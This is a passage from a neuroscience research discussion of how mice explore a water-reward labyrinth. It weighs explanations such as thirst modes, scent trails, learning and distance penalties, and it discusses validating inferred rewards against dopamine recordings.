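| A sound when the port comes back on | little change | waits for the sound | responds to the sound only when thirsty |

More than one explanation could be right, and such an experiment would then show how much each contributes.

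The existing data help a little. The nine remaining mice with water in the cage had no timer to track, yet they explored in the same patterns as the thirsty mice and spent 44 per cent of the night in the maze, compared with 47 per cent. So a model that attributes all the thirsty mice's exploration to the water task would be wrong.

Both groups were also most likely to re-enter the maze immediately after returning to the cage. The rate of re-entry fell fourfold over the next minute and then stayed steady. The mice may be keeping track of time, or hidden modes could produce this pattern. If some visits to the cage are brief and others are long rests, the mice still there after a minute are mostly resting.

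A mouse might use information that records of its location would miss, such as a scent trail it had left in the maze. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by rotating the maze 180 degrees for four trained mice, so that any trail would lead to the opposite dead end. Three of the four still went to the correct port before visiting that dead end. However, the rotation increased visits to the dead end by a factor of 1.8, and the mice collected water less often.

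Learning could also explain the behaviour, and none of these models handles it well. After 23 minutes, one mouse suddenly began collecting water five times as often, and 11 minutes later it became five times as likely to take long direct routes to the port. Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, suggest from modelling a different labyrinth that much of the learning happens before the first reward, as the mouse builds a model of its surroundings. A switching model could wrongly attribute a change caused by learning to a change in what the mouse wants. One check is whether the mode recurs, because thirst returns several times a night but a mouse doesn't usually unlearn a route.

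*Belief-based reinforcement learning explains the dynamics of memory-dependent navigation under uncertainty* combines two explanations of mouse behaviour, uncertain beliefs and a penalty for distance. Each simulated mouse has an uncertain belief about which of several ports will give water. In preliminary analyses, agents that only maximised water didn't match the real mice, and adding the distance penalty improved the fit substantially.

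Brain recordings can be used to check inferred rewards without relying on behaviour. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards for mice exploring an open arena and found that the average inferred reward correlated with recorded dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Its model used a skewed reward distribution because dopamine signals are known to be skewed, so a match between the shapes of the two distributions would be weaker evidence than the correlation. In the labyrinth, measuring thirst during filming would be even more useful, because it could show whether the "water" mode begins when the mouse gets thirsty or when it expects the port to be on.
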